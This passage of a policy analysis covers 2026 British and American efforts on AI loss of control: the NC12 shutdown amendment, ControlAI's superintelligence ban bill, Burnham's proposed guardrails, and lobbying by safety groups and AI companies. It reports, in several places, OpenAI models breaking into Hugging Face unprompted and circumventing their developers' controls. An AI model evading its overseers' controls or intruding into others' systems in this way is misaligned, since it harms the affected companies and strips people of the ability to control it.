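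Peers kept questioning the government. On 26 January a minister told them that the institute was tracking capabilities that would test the limits of human control, according to Westminster Brief, a site that republishes debates. On 3 February Lord Leong, a government whip, told Baroness Berger that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, according to Parallel Parliament. Ministers were therefore willing to repeat a very short timeline in public without proposing legislation in response.

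### New clause 12 and the shutdown power

In the spring Alex Sobel put the idea of an emergency shutdown into an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that updates security rules for essential services and their suppliers. ControlAI worked with him on the amendment, new clause 12 (NC12), according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs signed it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

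NC12 would not have created a kill switch directly. It would have let ministers make regulations under which the secretary of state could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one. Under the text in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the secretary of state would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that:

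- something had compromised one or more important network and information systems;
- an AI system had caused or contributed to this, whether or not it was acting autonomously;
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

The trigger covers both autonomous and directed attacks, so a minister would not have to determine during a crisis whether a person was behind one. Sobel's checks would require the minister to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate, and would let the operator go to the High Court, which could cancel the order or award compensation. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order and practise using it.

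The clause had a serious gap because it applied only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. It would usually not have covered a model that a company was still testing internally, and the Hugging Face breach began in a test. It would also have done little about a model running in an American data centre.

NC12 mentions superintelligence only in a list of possible causes of emergencies that ministers would have had to cover in a six-monthly report. The list includes systems that can "compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", among them systems "described as" superintelligent. No power or offence depended on those words. ControlAI therefore overstates the clause's effect when it says that NC12 defines superintelligence and could have been the first law to do so.

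The same wording appears elsewhere. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland who also thanked ControlAI for its support, spoke in the January moratorium debate of systems "compromising our national security and upending international stability". A peer about to retire from the Lords used very similar language in a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, comparing the threat with nuclear war. This suggests that ControlAI's supporters were working from shared text, though whether its lobbying changed any decisions is a separate question.

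The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June alongside many other proposals, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). MPs voted on three amendments that day. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists new clause 13 first, on reliance on foreign technology, which lost by 77 votes to 255, and then new clause 14. The Commons normally takes these votes in numerical order, so it seems that MPs never voted on Sobel's NC12.

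### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

On 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the breach, a minister told the Lords that a "regulation for growth Bill" would help Britain seize the opportunities of AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Less than two months later, Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence, which the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg had helped draft, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

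Sobel told the Commons on 8 September that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reported. He said no company, government or individual knew how to keep such a system under human control. He also said the country needed to "take back control", the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union. He was presenting a ban as a matter of sovereignty, which is more likely to win Conservative support than new regulations.

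#### A definition by outcome

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's bill, defines a superintelligence as a system that can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). The definition doesn't mention intelligence, whereas most definitions of superintelligence compare a system with human abilities.

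The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July count as an AI system under the draft, because they adapt their behaviour in ways their developers did not fully specify. They circumvented OpenAI's controls and Hugging Face's security, but neither company is on the list of authorities, so the models' actions would not meet the draft's test.

But the definition is about what a system can do. If the same models could also get into police or intelligence networks, a prosecutor could argue that they were able to circumvent an authority. The prosecutor would also have to show that this could seriously damage national security, and the draft doesn't define serious damage. The models would probably fall outside the definition, since the companies noticed the intrusion and regained control, but competent experts could disagree about that in court.

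The definition also does not require the system to act on its own. A hacking tool that only follows instructions could qualify if a hostile state could use it to cripple the police, although that would be misuse rather than loss of control. A system that was better than any human mathematician but could not get past the authorities would be legal, as would AlphaFold. The bill bans a kind of dangerous power, and calling that superintelligence is a little misleading.

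With this definition, courts would not have to measure intelligence, and Tarassenko's objection about narrow systems mostly disappears. The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed in the US Congress that month includes any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), so it would need a way to measure that ability. An outcome test is difficult because the surest way to find out whether a system can defeat the armed forces is to build it, so the draft relies on earlier signs.

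#### Precursors

The draft calls these signs "precursors" and treats each kind differently. Ministers could add to the lists.

| Precursor | What it must include | Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Large suppliers record who uses it, how much and for what, and all suppliers report suspected offences | A proportionate civil penalty |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons, all without meaningful human direction | Developers take precautions so that their systems do not get materially better at these | A fine for ignoring the precautions |
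| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | A ban | Up to life imprisonment; for companies, a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

The same maximum penalties apply to developing superintelligence itself, and the court would also order the destruction of the model.

The Hugging Face models clearly have the hacking skill, because they broke into other systems without anyone directing them to. Having the skill alone would not make them illegal. But under the draft, work designed to materially improve a precursor skill counts as facilitating superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. If the improvement is a side effect, the law would presume a substantial risk of developing or facilitating superintelligence, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the developer had been reckless about that risk.

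ControlAI's draft reaches well beyond superintelligence. A model that gets better at writing and repairing software will usually get better at breaking into it, because both tasks use much of the same knowledge. A British security company that trained an AI system to find holes in its clients' networks might be committing a serious crime, and its beneficial intentions would be no defence. The draft does require ministers to explain why each precaution is necessary, keep the burden proportionate to the risk, and set up a scheme to protect companies that report accidents. Even so, a developer could probably not keep improving a general-purpose model in Britain without worrying about prosecution.

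The ban on automated AI research may be too easy to avoid. It applies when an AI system shapes the research and no person has specified or approved the plans before each important stage. The draft's part on skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the part on research has no such wording. A company might therefore comply by having an engineer approve whatever the system proposed.

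The published draft also contains a mistake about penalties. The provision setting the fine for ignoring the precautions refers to an offence in section 13(7), which is about reviewing a ministerial assessment. The offence is in section 13(9). A committee would quickly correct this, but a private member's bill may never reach one.

#### Enforcement and the treaty

The home secretary would enforce the law. Inspectors could enter business premises and test a system without the company watching. In an emergency, the home secretary could order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months, even if the developer had broken no law, and could renew the order. The ban would bind the Crown, so the armed forces could not build superintelligence either.

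An offence would require a substantial part of the work to take place in Britain. OpenAI could keep training models in the United States without breaking British law. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, could be liable even if its computers were abroad, because the draft counts organisational and technical steps, as well as computation, as part of the work.

The draft would also oblige the home secretary to seek an international agreement banning superintelligence and restricting its precursors. Britain would have to convene or co-host a ministerial meeting in each half of the year, publish its negotiating objectives in its first annual report, and talk to its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The draft does not mention China, without which a worldwide ban would achieve little, so ministers would decide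 whether to include it. The domestic ban would start three months after royal assent, whatever other countries had done.

### The letter to Burnham and the second reading

The government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were leaving room for narrower measures against national security risks. The letter that more than 70 MPs and peers sent Burnham on 11 September was therefore an attempt to change his mind.

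Stan noted that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an international agreement, starting with "a coalition of the willing". The government again refused. The seventy signatories make up roughly one in twenty members of the two Houses. That is respectable support for banning a technology that doesn't exist yet, but nowhere near enough to pass a bill that the government opposes.

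Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law and then gives the bill a date for its second reading, the first proper debate on its principles. Sobel's bill was scheduled for Friday 13 November. Bills introduced this way usually come late in the queue on the few Fridays that the Commons sets aside for backbenchers, and if time runs out before MPs reach one, a single member can stop it by objecting. It is unclear whether MPs debated Sobel's bill that day, but it would have needed the government's help to go much further.

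Sobel, who was not hoping for a quick change in the law, argued in an article for PoliticsHome that the bill would force the government to reckon with the threat, and described the moment as an "early warning shot".

### The case against a ban

Markham's complaint about a one-sided moratorium fits Sobel's bill much better than it fitted Hunt's proposal, because under the bill Britain would stop first and negotiate afterwards. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so a British ban would do little to delay superintelligence unless others followed. It could also lead DeepMind to move its research elsewhere, leaving Britain with fewer jobs and less influence over the technology.

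Supporters can answer that some country has to go first, as Britain did on embryo research. The comparison only partly helps them, because a country that restricted embryo research did not have to fear that another would use the results to dominate it, and many people in Washington and Beijing do have that fear about AI. Supporters would reply that a system nobody can control gives its builder no advantage. That is true if they are right about control, but it will not persuade a government that believes it can keep control.

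Some opponents think a ban is premature. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher whom Tarassenko mentioned in the January debate, shares Bennett's doubts about language models. If they are right, a simple prohibition on superintelligence would do almost no harm, because nobody is about to build it. But the bill's rules on precursors would apply to today's models from the start, so it would impose a heavy burden even if superintelligence is decades away. This is a better argument against the bill than the general claim that a ban would suppress innovation.

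Enforcement is the other big problem. Tarassenko doubted that anyone could enforce a moratorium. The draft bill tries to address this by tracking computing power and sending in inspectors, which could work reasonably well inside Britain while advanced AI depends on large data centres. A treaty would need similar inspections in the United States and China, but neither the bill nor the speeches for it explain why those governments would agree.

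### Powers over foreign developers

The government was considering its own powers before Sobel's speech. Howse (2026) reported on 4 September, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. Ministers were also making essential services consider a wider range of data when deciding whether to report a cyber incident.

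Some peers wanted to narrow the reporting requirements instead. An amendment by Neville-Jones would have removed incidents that merely "could have had" a significant impact from the definition of a data centre incident, according to UK Parliament's list of amendments. This would have spared companies some paperwork, but it would also have excluded many near misses, such as an AI system escaping and being caught before it did any harm.

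In October the government added a clause on AI developers to the cyber bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them run their own tests, with sanctions for those that refused. The clause is connected to cyber security through the supply chain, since if an energy company or data centre used a model, the model and its developer could both come under the bill as a critical supplier.

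This is much of what Tarassenko had asked for in January. As Smith describes it, the clause would demand less of developers than Sobel's bill but would reach beyond Britain. Sobel's bill would have made building certain systems in Britain punishable by prison, but would not have covered foreign laboratories. The government would let developers build these systems, but wanted to be able to inspect developers wherever they were.

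Smith accepts that the risks are real but objects to how the government introduced the clause. Ministers added it at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament perhaps a single day to examine it. She also thinks Britain is in no position to make demands, because it has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. British companies also need those models for defence. That week somebody had used OpenAI's tools to discover a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70 per cent of websites use.

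Her main evidence is a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the European Union, which regulates AI much more heavily. The study does show that companies sometimes keep models out of smaller markets. But the British delays happened before the clause existed, so they don't show whether it would cause more, and the gap between Britain and the EU is only four percentage points. A company might also prefer to let the AI Security Institute test a model than lose a market of nearly 70 million people.

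The complaint about scrutiny is more convincing. The effect of such broad powers depends on how ministers use them, and one day of debate is not enough to find out what they intend. Sanctions also raise a practical question. If an American developer refused an inspection, Britain could fine it or restrict its model, but a restriction would hurt the British hospitals and energy companies that relied on the model.

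### Burnham and the Liaison Committee

At the end of November Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up mainly of Commons select committee chairs and questions the prime minister a few times a year. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives the government's summary, so it shows how Burnham wanted to present the risk more reliably than it shows what worried the committee.

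The prime minister said AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which systems could improve themselves without human direction, and that humans must always retain control over them. He had discussed this with the AI Security Institute, and that weekend with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In January Lloyd had told peers that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or twenty years, but the prime minister was now describing recursive self-improvement as a near-term danger, in language similar to Fairfax's.

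What he proposed was much closer to existing policy. He would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an agreement at the G20 that he called the Manchester Compact. It would have four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene;
- developers are open with governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
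- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He also asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. According to Downing Street's account, he did not propose a ban or a licence, and the account does not mention Sobel's bill.

The Lords and the prime minister were discussing the same danger but meant different things by control. Fairfax and Hunt held that nobody yet knew how to control a superintelligent system, so the safe course was not to build one. Burnham treated control as a standard that developers should meet while they continued their work. His first guardrail seems to imply that a developer must stop if it cannot tell when its system is going wrong, but he did not say so or explain who would make it stop.

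The two settings also encouraged different arguments. Peers had four minutes each and no vote at the end, so they could talk about extinction, Thomas Aquinas and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Burnham had to explain a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and said its speed suggested that the attackers had used AI. He ordered a review of every department's defences. The Budget had also provided another £500 million for AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. This associates loss of control with a problem that the government already has money and officials for, which makes action more likely, though most of that action will address hacking.

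Burnham promised that the institute would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. President Trump, the host of that meeting, had rejected limits on AI in September.

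## Specialist safety groups in Washington

More than 3,500 people lobbied the US federal government on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. Very few of them worked for groups mainly concerned with losing control of the technology. The Center for AI Policy had two lobbyists for all of Congress, and ControlAI started with little more than one person. The groups largely agree about the danger but ask for very different things.

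| Group | Main request to lawmakers |
|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy (closed in 2025) | Compulsory audits of the most advanced models, with a federal power to block their release |
| AI Policy Network | Federal testing of advanced AI, tighter control of chips, money for safety research |
| ControlAI | A worldwide ban on developing superintelligence |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | An international agreement to halt work towards superintelligence |
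| PauseAI US | A treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful systems |
| Future of Life Institute | A prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Money for government testing of AI |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Money for federal AI standards and research |
| Encode | Safety and transparency duties for developers, often through state laws |

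### The Center for AI Policy

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in June 2023. In *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*, they promised to turn policy ideas into legislative text while Congress was still interested, and to tell policymakers openly that they wanted to prevent extinction. They thought governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, and they wanted a law to make this possible.

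By January 2025 CAIP had ten staff, several of them former congressional aides. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, described their work in an appeal for donations that May. About once a quarter, the lobbyists met for half an hour with most of the aides responsible for AI. To reach new people, CAIP held happy hours and panels on subjects aides already cared about, such as AI and music. Many aides had never heard that AI could be catastrophic, and ControlAI found the same in Britain. Aides often asked what other groups thought of a proposal, because few offices want to support a bill that has no chance of passing.

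CAIP's main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, which it published in April 2024. A year later it revised the bill to rely more on private auditors and less on officials, hoping to attract Republicans. The main provisions were:

- independent audits of the most advanced general-purpose systems, and a small federal office that could block a release if it found an audit inadequate;
- security standards for the largest data centres, which would also have to identify their customers, and reports from wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter;
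- a right for groups of people to sue over an AI disaster that caused at least $1 billion in tangible damage;
- emergency powers to act against a system that was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control.

The case for mandatory audits is fairly strong. Outside evaluators need the company's permission and often work in a hurry on a prototype, so a legal requirement would give them more bargaining power. But an audit before release might have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, which began during a test.

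Green-Lowe counted 406 congressional meetings in under two years. He also reported that three offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, for example to give a safety office more power. He did not name the offices because that would have breached Washington etiquette, so outsiders cannot check the claim. None of the three bills passed. It is easier to verify that three offices quoted CAIP in press releases and that CAIP was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA.

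### What CAIP spent and why it closed

CAIP's disclosure filing for the first quarter of 2025 lists CAIP as both registrant and client, meaning that its own staff did the lobbying. It reported $77,591 in lobbying expenses, according to Legis1, a website that summarises such filings. The stated issue was "mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence", and CAIP used the same words in nearly all its filings. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* lists only one bill, the AI Labeling Act of 2023, so the filings show very little of what CAIP asked for.

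They also cover only a small part of its work. CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year, or $400,000 a quarter, so less than a fifth of its budget counted as lobbying. The rest paid for things like policy research, events and press work.

Legis1 gives conflicting totals for CAIP's lobbying. Its summary up to March 2025 gives $483,720 from nine filings, while its summary for the next quarter gives $531,720 from eight. A cumulative number of filings cannot fall, and the total rose by only $48,000 although CAIP reported $74,165 for the new quarter. The earlier summary had already listed $531,720 beside one lobbyist's name, so Legis1 may have confused that lobbyist's total with CAIP's.

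Adding the second-quarter sum to the two candidate totals gives $557,885 or $605,885, so CAIP probably disclosed between $530,000 and $610,000 over its life. The true figure could be higher, because ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists four other lobbyists for what is probably the same organisation, although Legis1 believed CAIP used only its own staff.

CAIP ran out of money in spring 2025. In 2024 donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour call, but a year later it had $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of May. Green-Lowe had unsuccessfully asked eight funders for help, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that none gave a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects or no longer believed politics was an effective route to AI safety, and some had heard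 from third parties that CAIP was a poor use of money. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* soon reported that CAIP had shut down for lack of funding.

In the same issue, Transformer noted the launch of another advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI. Donors had apparently not abandoned advocacy altogether, which suggests that some of their doubts were about CAIP itself. Green-Lowe had good reason to defend CAIP because he was asking for money, but he acknowledged that much of the founding team had quit and that for a time he had done at least three jobs at once.

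### The AI Policy Network's filings

The AI Policy Network, a non-profit that had registered to lobby a year earlier, asked for federal money for alignment and control research in its *Lobbying Report* (2026), dated 20 April. Jeffrey Starr signed the report, which covers four issue areas. It lists the network's registration number and the same address in Dover, Delaware, that the lobbying firm Skyline Capitol gave for the network when it registered with the Clerk of the House of Representatives.

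**Budget.** The network lobbied on "Funding of AI alignment & AI control research". Alignment research is about making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and control research is about preventing damage from systems that do not. The same line mentions "codifying and funding" the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. The executive branch created CAISI, and a later administration could close it. Codifying it would establish it in law.

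**Science.** The bills include the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which is the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and others on testing, audits and whistleblowers.

On defence, the network named two bills, including the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. It also named the monitoring of foreign work on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people).

**Trade.** Six of the seven bills concern chips or export controls. The seventh is about the effect of AI on jobs.

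The network's science, defence and trade entries also included the phrase "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". This is blunt language for a group with an otherwise conventional agenda. Nearly half of the fourteen bills it named would help the United States keep technology from its rivals, a goal that many members of Congress share whether or not they have considered superintelligence.

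The next *Lobbying Report* (2026), which Starr signed on 15 July, moves on to the 2027 budget and adds the annual defence bills and an AI Incident Reporting Act. Hugging Face disclosed the breach the next day, so the network was lobbying on incident reporting before lawmakers had an obvious example of an incident to report.

The network also hired lobbyists with political connections, including Chris Stewart, a Republican congressman until 2023, and former aides to the Democrats Richard Blumenthal, John Fetterman and Nancy Pelosi. In July it added a second former congressman, Anderson Ferguson. Stewart has also founded two super PACs with Brad Carson, the head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*.

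Legis1 put the network's spending for the first three quarters of 2025 at $349,000, made up of $264,000 in the network's own filings and $85,000 in Skyline's. This may count some money twice, because an organisation with its own lobbyists is supposed to include payments to outside firms in its total. If the network did this correctly, it spent $264,000. Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* gives a later figure of $130,000 for Skyline over four filings.

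The network has had some success getting members' attention. Mark Beall, its head of government affairs, testified about superintelligence to the House committee on China in June 2025. Representative Dusty Johnson thought the hearing had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

### ControlAI's American office

ControlAI first lobbied Congress on deepfakes. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Control AI* lists two lobbyists and three bills on the subject. The group began giving briefings on superintelligence in mid-2025, and Connor Leahy now leads its American work.

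By spring 2026, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and reached more than 90 congressional offices. lgonza and their co-author write that this took about nine months and the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. Miotti and colleagues said in their appeal to donors that it took five months and about one member of staff. Nine months fits better with the mid-2025 start date on ControlAI's page about its US work, and it makes the achievement less remarkable.

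Eighteen members is about 3 per cent of Congress. In Britain, García Martínez spoke directly to the parliamentarian in nine out of ten introductory briefings, but in Washington most of ControlAI's contact has been with staff. This is normal there, because members have larger offices and less time. It still matters for ControlAI's method, because an aide cannot sign a statement for a member and may not pass the argument on.

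ControlAI's pace was about the same as CAIP's. Each month, CAIP held roughly nine meetings per lobbyist, assuming it had two lobbyists throughout, and ControlAI reached about eight offices per lobbyist. The comparison is rough because CAIP counted repeat meetings. Miotti and colleagues say that a budget of $50 million a year would pay for about 18 advocates in Washington, enough to brief every member of Congress within three to six months.

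In September 2026 Miotti wrote that ControlAI had shared a draft bill with offices in both parties. It would prohibit superintelligence but allow other AI development, including for defence. He wants the United States to make agreements with individual countries, verify them through Western control of advanced chips, and deter anyone who refuses. He rejects a global regulator, and it would be hard to persuade Republicans to support one.

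Volunteers use similar material. Torres offers a briefing paper and a one-page card, made with resources from ControlAI and PauseAI, for half-hour meetings with congressional offices. The card includes advice that Torres says comes from more than 140 congressional briefings. The number probably comes from García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings, but those were with British lawmakers.

### Audits or a ban

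CAIP and ControlAI were equally willing to talk about extinction but disagreed about what to request. When Green-Lowe raised a ban or pause with congressional staff, he got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". Proposing compulsory audits led to further meetings, often with more senior people. He accepted that a worldwide moratorium would probably protect people better, but he saw no way to help bring one about.

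He also thought audits could prepare for a moratorium. The government had no list of the country's data centres and did not know who owned the most advanced chips, so it would need months to hire experts and set standards before it could order anybody to stop. CAIP's bill would have started that work early.

Green-Lowe also responded to people who wanted him to ask for less. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, were already pressing for voluntary federal standards and public computing power for academics. Green-Lowe endorsed such bills but expected Congress to pass them eventually without much help from CAIP. He also argued that voluntary standards would fail if even one company ignored them.

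Miotti and his colleagues believe that modest requests are part of the problem, and that governments have done little because experts keep softening the message. They give the example of a senator who asked Sam Altman whether his old warning about superhuman AI referred to jobs. Altman talked about employment and did not correct him. ControlAI wants to avoid half-measures, so it does not support moratoriums on data centres, even though this loses it potential allies who oppose data centres for other reasons.

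Neither side has good evidence about Congress. Green-Lowe's description of the meetings is first-hand, but it dates from before June 2025. By September 2026 Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Vice President JD Vance had told AI companies to stop if they were "building Frankenstein". A lobbyist who asks for a ban today would probably get a longer hearing. ControlAI's figures do not resolve the disagreement, because for Washington it has published only the number of briefings, and not how many people signed afterwards, as it did for Britain.

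The two strategies can also help each other. An office that finds a ban too extreme may find audits reasonable by comparison, and once it has accepted audits, it will already have the data and staff to enforce something stricter. Miotti and colleagues worry about the risk that Congress will pass a weak law and consider the subject closed. CAIP's experience gives no reason to dismiss that risk, since the bills with the best prospects were those proposing voluntary measures.

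Both groups also have to answer the objection that American restrictions would hand the lead to China. Green-Lowe argued that his bill would widen the American lead, because better security at data centres would slow the leak of technology. He also thought there was a moderate chance that China would see the danger and choose not to build unsafe superintelligence, in which case the United States would do best to behave responsibly too. He argued that haste would pay off only if reckless development produced an AI that served its makers and a three-week delay for testing let China overtake, a combination he considered very unlikely.

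This argument depends heavily on numbers that Green-Lowe's opponents would not accept. Many of these opponents expect developers to keep their systems under control, and a regulator that can refuse approval might delay a model by much more than three weeks. The AI Policy Network largely avoids the dispute by lobbying for chip controls and safety research together.

### The fellows in congressional offices

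In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was funding AI fellows in congressional offices. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which recruited the fellows and paid them while they worked for lawmakers considering AI legislation.

Critics objected that one donor's fear of distant catastrophes could draw attention away from harms such as discrimination. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's connections with OpenAI and Anthropic, which might benefit from licensing rules that smaller rivals could not afford to comply with. Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda and that the offices chose the fellows and directed their work.

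Congressional offices have little technical expertise, and Congress has for decades taken on fellows paid for with outside money, most famously scientists. The arrangement did not require fellows to promote Open Philanthropy's views. But a donor can have influence without giving instructions if the programme attracts people who already share the donor's concerns. Fellows do not count as lobbyists, so this influence would not appear in lobbying disclosure filings.

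The coverage may have made donors more cautious. A government relations professional who commented on Green-Lowe's appeal thought the coverage had increased the risk for prominent funders of federal policy work, but did not know whether it had affected CAIP. Another reader thought it was a mistake to give in to "one or two hit pieces". Green-Lowe claimed that CAIP had helped improve the press's view of AI safety groups, which had been portrayed as a billionaires' pet project, but his own fundraising suggests that donors were less reassured than journalists.

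### Who pays now

Jaan Tallinn, one of ControlAI's backers, also funded CAIP, according to a reader of Green-Lowe's appeal. The same reader suspected, but was not confident, that large donors avoid groups that might slow AI down because they or their friends have invested in AI companies. Tallinn is a counterexample, since he invested early in Anthropic but has paid for campaigns against the industry's plans.

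The Future of Life Institute lobbies and gives grants. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists four lobbyists, and CAIP was hoping for a grant from the institute when CAIP ran out of money. A small Washington group's survival may therefore depend on a larger group with its own legislative agenda.

The AI Policy Network's donors are harder to identify. It is a 501(c)(4), like ControlAI's American arm, so it can keep their names private.

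The groups have also faced questions about money and motive in the states. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reported that Encode and a partner group had hired the same Nebraska law firm as lobbyists within days of each other. A spokesman replied that the public overwhelmingly supported AI safeguards in every state where his group worked, and that this probably explained why elected officials were approaching it.

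## How AI companies lobby on safety rules

Most large AI companies want Congress to set national rules for AI, largely to replace state laws. They disagree about how strict the rules should be, and a few now ask for binding safety requirements. Their lobbying operations are far larger than those of the specialist safety groups, although much of the companies' lobbying is unrelated to loss of control.

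### The scale of the lobbying

Public Citizen counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, up 168 per cent since 2022. Because one lobbyist can have several clients, it also counted lobbyist-client pairings. Companies and their trade associations accounted for 82 per cent of the 6,110 pairings, and unions, universities and advocacy groups made up the rest.

The US Chamber of Commerce employed the most lobbyists, with 91. Microsoft had 63, Meta 55, the tax software company Intuit 51, Amazon 48, Google 45 and the chip designer Nvidia 28. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears among the thirty or so largest employers.

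These numbers are a better measure of how many businesses have an interest in AI than of how many oppose safety rules. Public Citizen counted anyone whose filings mentioned AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles even once in 2025, so the total could include a lobbyist who spent nearly all year on tax. It also missed people who worked on data centres but used vaguer terms in their filings, such as "energy infrastructure".

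Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). They earned $37.2 million of that in the fourth quarter, 38 per cent more than in the same quarter of 2024. Companies also employ lobbyists directly, and their own filings are a better guide to what each one spends.

The table compares the third quarter of 2025 with each company's latest figure. The 2025 figures come from two Axios articles, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Meta's 2026 figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and Google's and Microsoft's come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The other three companies' 2026 figures come from Infobae's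 *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

| Company | July–September 2025 | Latest figure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | $5.9 million (July–September) |
| Google | $3.6 million | $3.57 million (April–June) |
| Microsoft | $2 million | $2.69 million (April–June) |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $2.15 million (July–September) |
| Anthropic | $1 million | $2.11 million (July–September) |
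| OpenAI | $0.92 million | $1.53 million (July–September) |

Anthropic's lobbying spending doubled in a year, while Meta's hardly changed. Anthropic spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of 2023, when it had just registered to lobby, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

Other counts are higher. Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026) reports $5.3 million for Google's parent company, Alphabet, in the second quarter. That figure may be higher because Alphabet owns other businesses that lobby. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but their own filings add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, since Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from the tax code and the other two use the one in the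 lobbying act. That makes Nvidia hard to compare with the others, but it doesn't explain why POGO's total is higher than the sum of the three companies' filings. POGO may have added the reports of outside firms and counted some money twice.

### Meta and the AI Policy Network

The AI Policy Network, a safety group that lobbies for federal testing and chip controls, disclosed $264,000 in lobbying spending in its own filings for the first three quarters of 2025, an average of $88,000 a quarter. In the third quarter, Meta spent about 66 times that average and OpenAI about ten times. If the network's total excludes the fees its outside firm reported, its average was about $116,000 a quarter, and Meta spent about 50 times as much.

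Meta's filings cover far more than AI safety. Axios reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its lobbyists worked on children's online safety, privacy and energy. If frontier AI safety made up a tenth of Meta's spending in the 2025 quarter, the ratio would fall from 66 to about 7. OpenAI is a closer match because AI is its whole business, but its lobbyists also work on copyright and cloud computing. The network's filings also cover chips and jobs.

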